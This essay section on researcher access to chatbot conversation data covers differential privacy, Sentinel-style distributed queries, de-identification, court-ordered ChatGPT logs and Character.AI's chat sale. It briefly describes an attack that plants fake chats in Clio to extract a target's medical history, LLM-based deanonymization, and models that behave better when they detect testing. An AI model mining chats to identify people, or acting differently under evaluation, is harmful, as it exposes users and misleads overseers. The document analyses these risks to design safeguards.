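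All five rows could fit within a yearly ε of 1. For each sign of distress, one monthly table could sort every user by age, country, hours, model version and whether they had a flag. Each person would be in exactly one cell, and the same table would supply the user counts and the histogram. With three signs of distress, the year's releases would be:

36 monthly tables + 12 totals of person-time + 3 yearly tables of recurrence = 51

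Each release would get an ε of 1/51, and the noise in each table cell would have a standard deviation of about 72 people. A cell with 1,500 flagged users would then nearly always be accurate to within about 10%. If 0.07% of users were flagged, that cell would cover about two million users. Monthly figures for teenagers in a small country would be far too noisy. Publishing quarterly would cut the number of releases to 19 and the standard deviation to 27. Neighbouring countries or age bands could also share a cell.

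The budget would start again each year, so someone who used the chatbot for five years could reach a total of 5. This weakness of regular publication is a reason to agree on a few useful tables instead of publishing everything researchers might like. Differential privacy also covers only the data the provider releases, so it would not help if hackers stole the original records.

### What Google has published

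Google has already applied these methods to chatbot conversations. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that summarises what people use a chatbot for. It groups similar conversations using a differentially private method, adds noise to the size of each group, and drops any group whose noisy size is below a threshold. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a language model chooses up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a separate step writes a summary from the most common keywords without access to the conversations. The total ε is the sum of the ε values used for grouping, group sizes and keyword counts.

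Anthropic's tool Clio instead uses language models to remove private details and sets a minimum group size. Privacy is harder to guarantee this way. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private facts from summaries that a local copy of Clio produced.

In November 2026, Google researchers used Urania to analyze 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people had created or edited images. They sorted the conversations into about 800 groups and measured 21 features of each, such as whether the user wanted people in the picture (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation*). All the statistics together had an ε of no more than 0.04. A lower ε means stronger privacy, and experts consider an ε of 1 strong.

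However, the study protected individual conversations rather than individual users. By basic composition, the guarantee for someone with 100 conversations in the data could be as weak as ε = 4. The noise also prevented precise comparisons of how people worded their requests. Every researcher worked for Google, so the study shows that a provider can publish differentially private statistics about millions of chats, but not that outsiders can choose what the provider measures.

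The method would also work better for counting known signs of distress than for discovering new kinds of harm. Urania drops small groups, and Tucker-Ray and colleagues excluded any with fewer than 50 conversations, so a provider would probably miss a new kind of delusion that appeared in 30 conversations out of two million.

### Sending the question to the data

Researchers can also get totals from several companies through a distributed query, in which each data holder runs the researchers' question on its own records and returns only the totals. The FDA's Sentinel System, which helped the agency investigate a possible link between weight-loss drugs and suicidal thoughts, works this way.

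In 2007, Congress ordered the FDA to set up a system for actively monitoring drug safety. The system, called Sentinel, was operating at full scale by 2016. FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access to the Sentinel System* describes how it works. Health insurers and other partners convert their records into a common format, so that a prescription or a diagnosis looks the same in every database. Sentinel's operations centre writes one program and sends it to every partner. Each partner runs the program behind its own firewall and returns results without names or other identifying details, so the FDA never has direct access to the records.

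The Sentinel Initiative reports that by October 2025 its network held 1.5 billion person-years of data on 405 million patients with both drug and medical coverage, and was still collecting data on 138.7 million of them. The total exceeds the US population partly because someone who changes insurer may get a second identifier and be counted again.

A network of chatbot providers would have the same problem. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Claude would appear as two users, so a researcher who added the companies' counts would overestimate how many people use chatbots. The total hours would still be correct, but each company would see only part of that person's use. Someone who spent 90 minutes a day on each chatbot would not appear in either company's count of people above two hours a day.

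The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the CDC set up with healthcare organisations in 1990, shows how regular monitoring can help. It covered about 12 million people in early 2021 (Healthcare Innovation's *Vaccine Safety Datalink Relies on EHR Data From Integrated Health Systems*, 2021). Eleven organisations now supply health records in a common format. Every week, researchers compare the rates of particular illnesses after a vaccine with those in a comparison group, and investigate if the difference passes a set limit (CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*). The National Academies consider the Datalink better suited to testing hypotheses than the voluntary reports in VAERS.

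A regulator could check chatbots weekly in the same way, comparing users of a new model with users of the old one. It would have to set the limit carefully, because if each weekly check had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be 93%.

Sentinel's partners have records of both the drugs a patient received and the illnesses a doctor later diagnosed. Chatbot companies couldn't build an equivalent network alone because they lack users' medical diagnoses. A query to them could return only the total number of users and the number flagged. To count diagnoses among heavy users, someone would have to match accounts with medical records, and would need consent or legal authority to do it.

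### What providers would need

The Center for Humane Technology wants AI companies to build a shared query system and cites Sentinel as a precedent. Anthropic has come closest to trying this, but only with its own data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Claude, running on Anthropic's servers, answered the questions for each conversation, and the researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations.

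The contracts limited Anthropic's review to four matters: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. In each study, Anthropic's staff removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations and told the researchers why. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company, but Anthropic had chosen partners it already knew, and its staff made the final decision about which data to share.

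The pilot was slow. Work with the partners began in February, and two of the three groups had not finished writing up their results when Anthropic described the pilot in August. Badly worded questions caused much of the difficulty. They put conversations into misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to find the mistakes. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

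Much of the minimum release would avoid this problem, because a computer can count active users and hours without interpreting anything. But the pilot could not have produced that release. Each study used its own random sample of conversations, and the tool could not follow users over time, so researchers couldn't have learned how many weeks a person's distress lasted.

A network of several companies would first have to agree on definitions, including whether opening the app makes someone an active user, how long a pause must last to end a session, and whether one flag is enough to count a person as distressed. The companies could use the same classifier instructions, such as those Sharma and colleagues published, but each would still have to measure the classifier's error rates on its own conversations, because a classifier that works well on Claude's users may do worse on teenagers talking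 to companion characters.

An independent auditor would also have to check that each query ran on complete data, to catch omissions like the one in Facebook's dataset. The Sentinel Initiative publishes programs for reviewing the quality of its partners' data. An auditor of chatbot data could also compare the totals with billing records, server logs and the user numbers that companies give to investors.

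The auditor could also open test accounts without telling the provider, use them for known amounts of time, and then look inside the system to see whether the query had counted them. If the auditor opened 500 accounts and the query counted them all, the share of similar accounts missing from the data would probably be below 0.6%. The accounts would need to vary in age, country, settings and length of use, because the missing records may all belong to one kind of user. Facebook's omission affected people whose politics the company couldn't determine, so test accounts with obvious political views would not have revealed it.

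### Whether privacy justifies withholding totals

Privacy is a weak reason to withhold all data about large groups. A provider could release every row of the minimum table for a large country while limiting what anyone could learn about a particular user. Anthropic doesn't consider facts about large groups of anonymous users, or findings that make the company look bad, to be privacy harms.

The argument is much stronger for small groups. Noise protects individuals, but an accurate statistic about a group can still harm its members. If a provider reported that a third of the users in one small religious congregation showed signs of suicidal planning, the report might harm every member, whether or not they used the chatbot. Tables by broad age band and country would avoid groups that small. A local health service that wanted figures for one town might have to accept a yearly total or no figures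 at all.

Trade secrets are a better reason than privacy for withholding some of the figures. A competitor could see from a histogram of hours by age and country where a product was most popular and which new model had made people stay longer. Differential privacy would not hide this, because it is designed to keep large totals accurate. Still, OpenAI already announces its weekly users, and EU law requires it to publish some national figures. Delaying the other figures by six months would reduce their commercial value.

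Rival insurers such as Aetna cooperate in Sentinel, keeping their own records and answering the same queries (Sentinel Initiative). A chatbot network could likewise publish only combined totals. Researchers could use these to study whether heavy chatbot use in general is associated with illness, but a regulator deciding about one companion app would need that app's own figures. The provider could give those to the regulator in confidence, but outsiders could not then check them.

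Companies probably worry more about legal liability than privacy when deciding whether to publish the number of flagged users, because a bereaved family's lawyer could use it as evidence. The number of active users or the hours they spent would be much less useful to that lawyer, so liability is a poor reason to withhold these denominators. A company might even want to publish them, since a large denominator makes the reported cases look rare. A law requiring every company to publish its number of flagged users would remove the disadvantage of publishing first, but not the risk of being sued.

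Comparing rates between companies is a separate problem, because each company would gain from choosing definitions that lower its own rate. Suppose a chatbot has a million users who wrote a message in the past month, and a classifier flags 1,000 of them, or 1 per 1,000. If the company also counts another million people who only opened the app, the rate falls to 0.5 per 1,000. If it then counts only users flagged in two separate conversations, and 400 people qualify, the rate falls to 0.2 per 1,000, which is 80% lower than the original rate even though no one has been helped.

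Changes in reporting rules can also raise the numbers. In October 2026 the US health department proposed paying doctors to report suspected vaccine injuries to VAERS. Jake Scott, a physician, argues in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries* that such measures will increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rise. Similarly, a chatbot company might put off improving its classifier because a better one could detect more cases and raise its reported count, even if actual harm had not increased.

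An outside body could prevent the cruder tricks by fixing the definitions and making companies run the old and new classifiers side by side for several months after any change. It would be harder to stop a company from training its chatbot to change the subject whenever a user mentioned suicide. Users would then write fewer messages for the classifier to flag, and the published rate would fall even if they were as desperate as before. Regulators would need to compare the rate with data the company doesn't control, such as hospital admissions or questionnaires that independent researchers send to a random sample of users.

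## How can researchers study the conversations without exposing users?

Conversations are much harder to protect than totals, because the details that make them useful to a researcher can also identify the person who wrote them. Providers usually start with de-identification, which means removing or masking names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details. The life story remains. Suppose a woman in a city of 500,000 adults tells a chatbot that she is a nurse, that she got divorced this year and that she has twins. If half the adults are women, one woman in 40 is a nurse, one nurse in 100 got divorced this year and one of those in 50 has twins, the number of people who fit is:

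500,000 × 1/2 × 1/40 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 1.25

Her colleagues could probably recognise her, although she never gave her name.

Long histories are harder to clean than single conversations. Suppose software catches 99% of identifying details. If a conversation contains two of them, there is a 2% chance that at least one will slip through. If a year of chats contains 500, the chance is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

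So de-identification works worst on long histories, which researchers need if they want to see how a delusion developed.

### How de-identification has failed

In 2006, America Online released the searches of 650,000 users without their names. Two New York Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches, as OpenAI (2025) pointed out in a court filing discussed below.

Language models have since made this kind of detective work much easier. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI tool had asked professionals about their use of AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li examined 24 of the interviews with scientists and used widely available models that could search the web to link six of them to specific scientific works, and in some cases to a particular person. Scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish detailed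 accounts of their work, so the rate for ordinary chatbot users could be much lower. But many of those users describe their lives on social media, which could also help identify them.

Someone who already knows a few harmless facts about a person can also use them to find that person's record and learn the rest. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin et al., 2025) tested this on a collection of medical exam questions that describe patients, and found that a commercial tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74% of the information. No real patients were at risk, but the descriptions resemble what people tell a chatbot about their health.

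De-identification is still worth doing because it prevents casual recognition, but researchers also need limits on who can read the text and what information can leave the system.

### Analysis inside the provider

Software can read the conversations so that people don't have to. In Anthropic's tool Clio, a language model writes a short summary of each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups that are too small, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. The analyst sees only the descriptions and the size of each group.

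Any of these steps can fail. A summary may keep a revealing detail, and the final check may miss it. The minimum group size protects people only if the group contains many different users. Annamalai and colleagues attacked Clio by planting fake chats designed to end up in the same group as a target's chat. If the minimum is 50 and an attacker supplies 49, the group's description may reveal what the other person said. They recovered the target's medical history in 39% of cases, knowing only the target's basic demographics and one symptom. The targets were invented, and a real attacker would also need to see the group descriptions.

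Outsiders can already submit questions to such a system on a small scale, as the Stanford, Oxford and METR groups did in Anthropic's pilot. A provider could go further and run an outside team's classifier on its conversations, using the team's definitions and instructions, and return only counts. Moore and colleagues' coding tool for delusional chats would be an obvious candidate.

But a researcher could also use a classifier to search for a particular person. For example, someone who knows a divorced nurse with twins could search for users who fit that description and have mentioned suicide. A count of 1 could reveal that the nurse had. The provider would have to review each classifier, suppress small counts and watch for sets of queries that differ by one person. Those checks would also let the provider reject questions it dislikes, so an outside body should hear appeals.

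The main scientific weakness is that the researchers can't see the classifier's mistakes. They could write several hundred conversations with known labels and have the provider mix them into the data. If 100 of these showed delusions and the classifier flagged 80, its sensitivity would be about 80%, give or take eight percentage points. Invented conversations may be easier to classify than real ones, so chats donated by consenting users would make a better test. Researchers would read and label these chats, then compare their labels with the classifier's results for the same accounts.

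### Secure research environments

Some questions need a human reader. A clinician may be able to tell whether "I want to disappear" expresses despair or embarrassment, but may need to read the previous month's chats to do it.

In a secure research environment, an intermediary or the provider loads de-identified conversations onto a controlled computer system. Approved researchers log in to analyse them but can't copy anything out. The system records what they do, and a member of staff checks any result before they publish it. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, describes a stricter version called a data clean room. Researchers there can analyse the data and calculate totals but never see the raw records.

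Checking tables is routine. Staff might, for example, reject any table with a cell that represents fewer than ten people. Quotations are more difficult because if the user posted the same words online, a search may lead to their name. Researchers may therefore have to paraphrase. They might also want to export a classifier they trained on the conversations, but such a model can memorise passages from its training data, so releasing it could expose some of the conversations.

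A researcher can also photograph the screen or recognise a neighbour's story. Providers can reduce these risks by limiting how much anyone reads. For example, software could analyse 20 million conversations while clinicians read 500 of them (0.0025%) to measure the software's errors.

### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

A copyright lawsuit has already given outsiders access to millions of ChatGPT conversations. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and wanted the conversations to check whether ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers first asked the court for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer.

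The two sides then disagreed about whether the publishers should receive the whole sample or only the conversations related to their articles. On 10 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in de-identified form.

OpenAI objected that nearly all of the 20 million conversations were irrelevant. The publishers had estimated that only 200 to 1,200 of them, or 0.001% to 0.006%, might support their claims. OpenAI offered to find these with search terms. It cited a case about the weight-loss service Noom, in which a judge had required search terms instead of giving the plaintiffs every chat from a larger group of users. It also argued that de-identification can't guarantee anonymity, and that private conversations remain sensitive even without names.

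Judge Wang had pointed to another copyright case, in which Anthropic had to produce a sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered its whole sample, so that court never had to weigh users' privacy against a demand for their conversations.

In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders. He found that Judge Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). He also rejected OpenAI's proposal to search for relevant conversations first (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). According to the National Law Review, Judge Wang had relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, their de-identification, and a protective order that governs how the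 parties use the evidence.

OpenAI says it has complied. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant to the case. In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). The parties still had to discuss privacy protections for those logs (Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026)).

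The case is a useful precedent because a provider prepared tens of millions of conversations for outsiders to analyse, though it doesn't show that the de-identification worked. If each of the 20 million conversations contained one identifying detail and OpenAI's software caught 99% of those details, 200,000 would remain.

OpenAI's argument about relevance would also be weaker against an epidemiologist. Someone measuring how common suicidal thoughts are among users needs the conversations that a classifier didn't flag too, because they belong in the denominator and may include cases it missed. Search terms would miss a user who wrote only that everyone would be better off without her.

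The publishers' sample probably contains many conversations relevant to mental health. OpenAI reported signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05% of messages. If the same share of conversations in the sample showed such signs, there would be about 10,000 of them. But the publishers got access because the logs were relevant to their legal claim. A psychiatrist without such a claim has no right to the logs in the United States, and the protective order would normally prevent the publishers from passing them on.

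The sample would also be a poor way to follow people over time. If it contained one in every 1,000 conversations, someone with 500 conversations would have a 61% chance of not appearing in it. A health researcher would learn more from the complete histories of 40,000 people with 500 conversations each, which also come to 20 million conversations, but those histories would be much harder to de-identify.

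OpenAI's older conversations are also difficult to search because the company compresses them and stores them offline, where only a little information, such as the date, remains searchable. To search the text of its whole archive, OpenAI would have to decompress billions of conversations. Running a classifier on new conversations as they arrive should be much easier than searching old ones to answer a new question.

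### Donation tools and long-term cohorts

Researchers can also ask users first. Nicholas describes three kinds of donation tool, which differ mainly in how much control the provider has.

| Tool | What the user does | What researchers get | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Logs in and approves the study | Whatever the provider allows | The provider may leave out the chatbot's replies or supply only the latest chats |
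| Export | Downloads their history and sends it | Often a fairly complete history | The option may be hard to find, and people may share more than they meant to |
| Browser extension | Installs it | What appears on the screen | It is hard to use with phone apps, may stop working after a redesign, and may be legally risky |

Nicholas prefers an API because, if it is well designed, people know exactly what they are sharing and can withdraw at any time. The company could vet researchers but should not have final approval of their papers. Researchers who use exports depend less on the company's goodwill, since European and Californian law gives people a right to obtain their data.

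A better tool would run partly on the user's own device, where it could remove names before uploading anything and let the user withhold particular conversations. It could also record the number and length of the withheld conversations, so that researchers would at least know how much was missing.

The Center for Humane Technology suggests UK Biobank as a model. Half a million people have agreed to let UK Biobank follow their health, and approved researchers anywhere in the world can study the data. A chatbot cohort of the same size would include about 133 first episodes of psychosis a year at the pooled rate Jongsma and colleagues found. That is slightly more than the 125 patients a case-control study would need to detect a doubling of risk among heavy users. Researchers would also have the chats from before each person became ill.

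Such a cohort would be expensive, and volunteers are rarely typical. Only about one in 18 people invited to join UK Biobank took part. The organisers would also need to plan for participants who become too ill to renew their consent. They could ask people at enrolment, while they are well, whether collection may continue if they become psychotic or die. Without this agreement, researchers would tend to lose the records of the people who suffered the most harm.

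Users may also misunderstand what they are agreeing to. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Participants mistakenly believed that the law protecting what they told a therapist also covered what they told a chatbot. They tended to consider emotional disclosures less sensitive than financial or location data.

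The sample is too small to show how common these beliefs are, but the beliefs are a reason not to treat accepting a provider's terms as consent to research. A donation tool could show people some of their most personal messages before asking them to confirm the donation.

### Linking chats to medical and death records

Researchers have to match chatbot accounts with medical records to find out whether users were later hospitalized or died. They can use a trusted third party to keep names separate from the rest of the data.

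The provider sends a third party a list of names or email addresses, each with a random code. The health service does the same with its own codes. The third party works out which codes belong to the same person and passes on only the matched codes. The provider then sends hours of use or classifier flags to a secure research environment, the health service sends diagnoses there, and the matched codes link the two datasets.

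| Who | Names | Chatbot use | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes | Yes | No |
| Health service | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trusted third party | Yes | No | No |
| Researchers | No | Yes | Yes |

This arrangement fails if two of the parties combine what they know. The lists can also leak information. If the health service sends only the names of psychiatric patients, the third party learns who those patients are, so the health service should send a list of everyone it serves.

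Private matching lets two organisations compare lists without showing them to each other. Each turns every email address into a number, H, and raises it to a secret power, *a* for the provider and *b* for the health service. They exchange the results, and each applies its own power to the other's list. Because the order makes no difference, an address on both lists ends up as the same number:

(Hᵃ)ᵇ = (Hᵇ)ᵃ

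They do this using arithmetic that nobody can practically reverse to recover the address. Scrambling each address with only a public formula would be much weaker, because anyone could scramble millions of likely addresses and look for matches.

Private matching could provide the counts for a case-control study without anyone sharing chats. A hospital could send the scrambled addresses of 200 patients and 400 controls, and learn only that 60 of the patients and 80 of the controls were heavy users. The system would need a minimum list size, because a hospital that sent a single address would learn whether that person was a heavy user. A hospital could learn the same thing by comparing the counts for two longer lists that differed only by that person.

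Errors in matching accounts to medical records may be a bigger problem in practice than weak encryption. People share accounts, have several, or sign up with an address their doctor doesn't have. Suppose heavy users, who are a fifth of all users, develop psychosis at a rate of 40 per 100,000 a year and other users at 20. If one in five matches linked an account to a random person's record, researchers would find rates of about 37 and 21, and the rate ratio would fall from 2 to 1.8. Missing matches could bias the result in either direction if people who are becoming ill are more likely to use an anonymous account.

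Cohort members could consent to record linkage when they join. Linking the records of everyone who uses a chatbot would require a law, and would be hard to justify unless the results were released only as totals.

### Two proposals for access

The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Center for Humane Technology both want researchers to see how people use chatbots, but they ask for different data. In August 2024, when Nicholas wrote, no AI company was publicly known to have shared usage data with outside researchers. He wanted policymakers to know which predicted harms were actually happening. He recommended data donation tools, company reports on sensitive uses such as health advice, and pilot programs giving researchers direct access. He also asked lawmakers to protect researchers who collect chats with users' permission.

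Nicholas left information about individual users out of his proposal because the risk of re-identification was high. The Center for Humane Technology, writing in August 2026, wants researchers to relate each anonymous user's transcripts over time to demographics, health scores and measures of loneliness. It also points out that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result, a problem that studies of real conversations would avoid.

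The newer proposal suits the research better, because researchers can't tell from unconnected conversations whether a user got worse. It also poses a greater privacy risk, and Nicholas's doubt about whether clean rooms and similar methods protect people well enough is still reasonable two years later. Records that follow a person should therefore stay with the provider, in a secure environment or in a consented cohort, and researchers shouldn't be able to download them.

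Companies also have commercial reasons to prevent downloads. Nicholas describes how researchers at Berkeley trained a model for about $300 on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and it reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance. Keeping the conversations on a controlled system addresses much of this commercial concern.

The Center for Humane Technology says its shared query system depends entirely on whether the leading labs are motivated to act, so it proposes developing large-scale data donation at the same time. That is sensible, especially since a group of donors could help test the companies' classifiers.

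### The case against access

Some people would reasonably prefer that no researcher saw their chats, however good the safeguards. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes ChatGPT as a place where people handle "some of the most personal parts of their lives". Chatbots sometimes encourage people to share personal details by giving false assurances. In a consumer group's test, a Character.AI "therapist" promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me" (Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

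People may stop asking for help if they expect strangers to read their chats. OpenAI made this argument to the court but supported it with opinion rather than measurements. The possible harm is still serious. If 1% of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning in a week stopped confiding in ChatGPT, that would be 12,000 people. Some might talk to a friend or a doctor instead, but others might tell nobody. OpenAI could test for this by checking whether conversations about mental health became less common after the dispute made headlines in November 2025.

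Any effect on users would probably depend on the form of access. Providers already run classifiers on people's chats, so one more automated count adds little exposure, but having a stranger read a transcript is much more intrusive.

Research can also conflict with deleting data early. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued during the dispute that a company that cared about privacy would collect less data and keep it for less time (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*). The publishers had earlier asked the court to make OpenAI keep all conversations, even those users had deleted. OpenAI fought the request and says it restored users' control.

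A research programme should not require providers to keep every conversation. They could run agreed classifiers each week, save the flags and hours of use for each account, and delete the text on schedule. Researchers could then apply a better classifier to old conversations only if the users had agreed to longer storage.

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why promises about stored conversations need to bind any new owner. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put substantially all its assets up for sale (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). A newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, initially offered $10 million. That deal depended on a court order allowing Character.AI to transfer chats without users' further consent (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026)).

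A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the planned sale of Character.AI users' chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. The records linked each chat to a profile, an internet address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score. The terms at that time would not have required the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or delete data when users asked. North Carolina's attorney general said the court has ordered an independent ombudsman to review the privacy consequences of any sale (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026)).

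On 2 December, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. The company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the chats will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, and that under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. If it approves those terms, the buyer will still receive the chats of any child who registered as an adult.

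The buyer would get much of what researchers want, including linked histories and risk scores, without having to show that it would use them in the public interest. Excluding the minors' accounts is right, but it leaves open what happens to them. They include chats from before Character.AI's 2025 ban on open-ended chat for minors, and could be some of the best evidence about how teenagers used companion chatbots. Keeping millions of children's private conversations for research that nobody has yet approved would be hard to defend. But before any deletion, the court could require the company to count the minors who used the service, the hours they spent on it, and the minors it had flagged as at risk.
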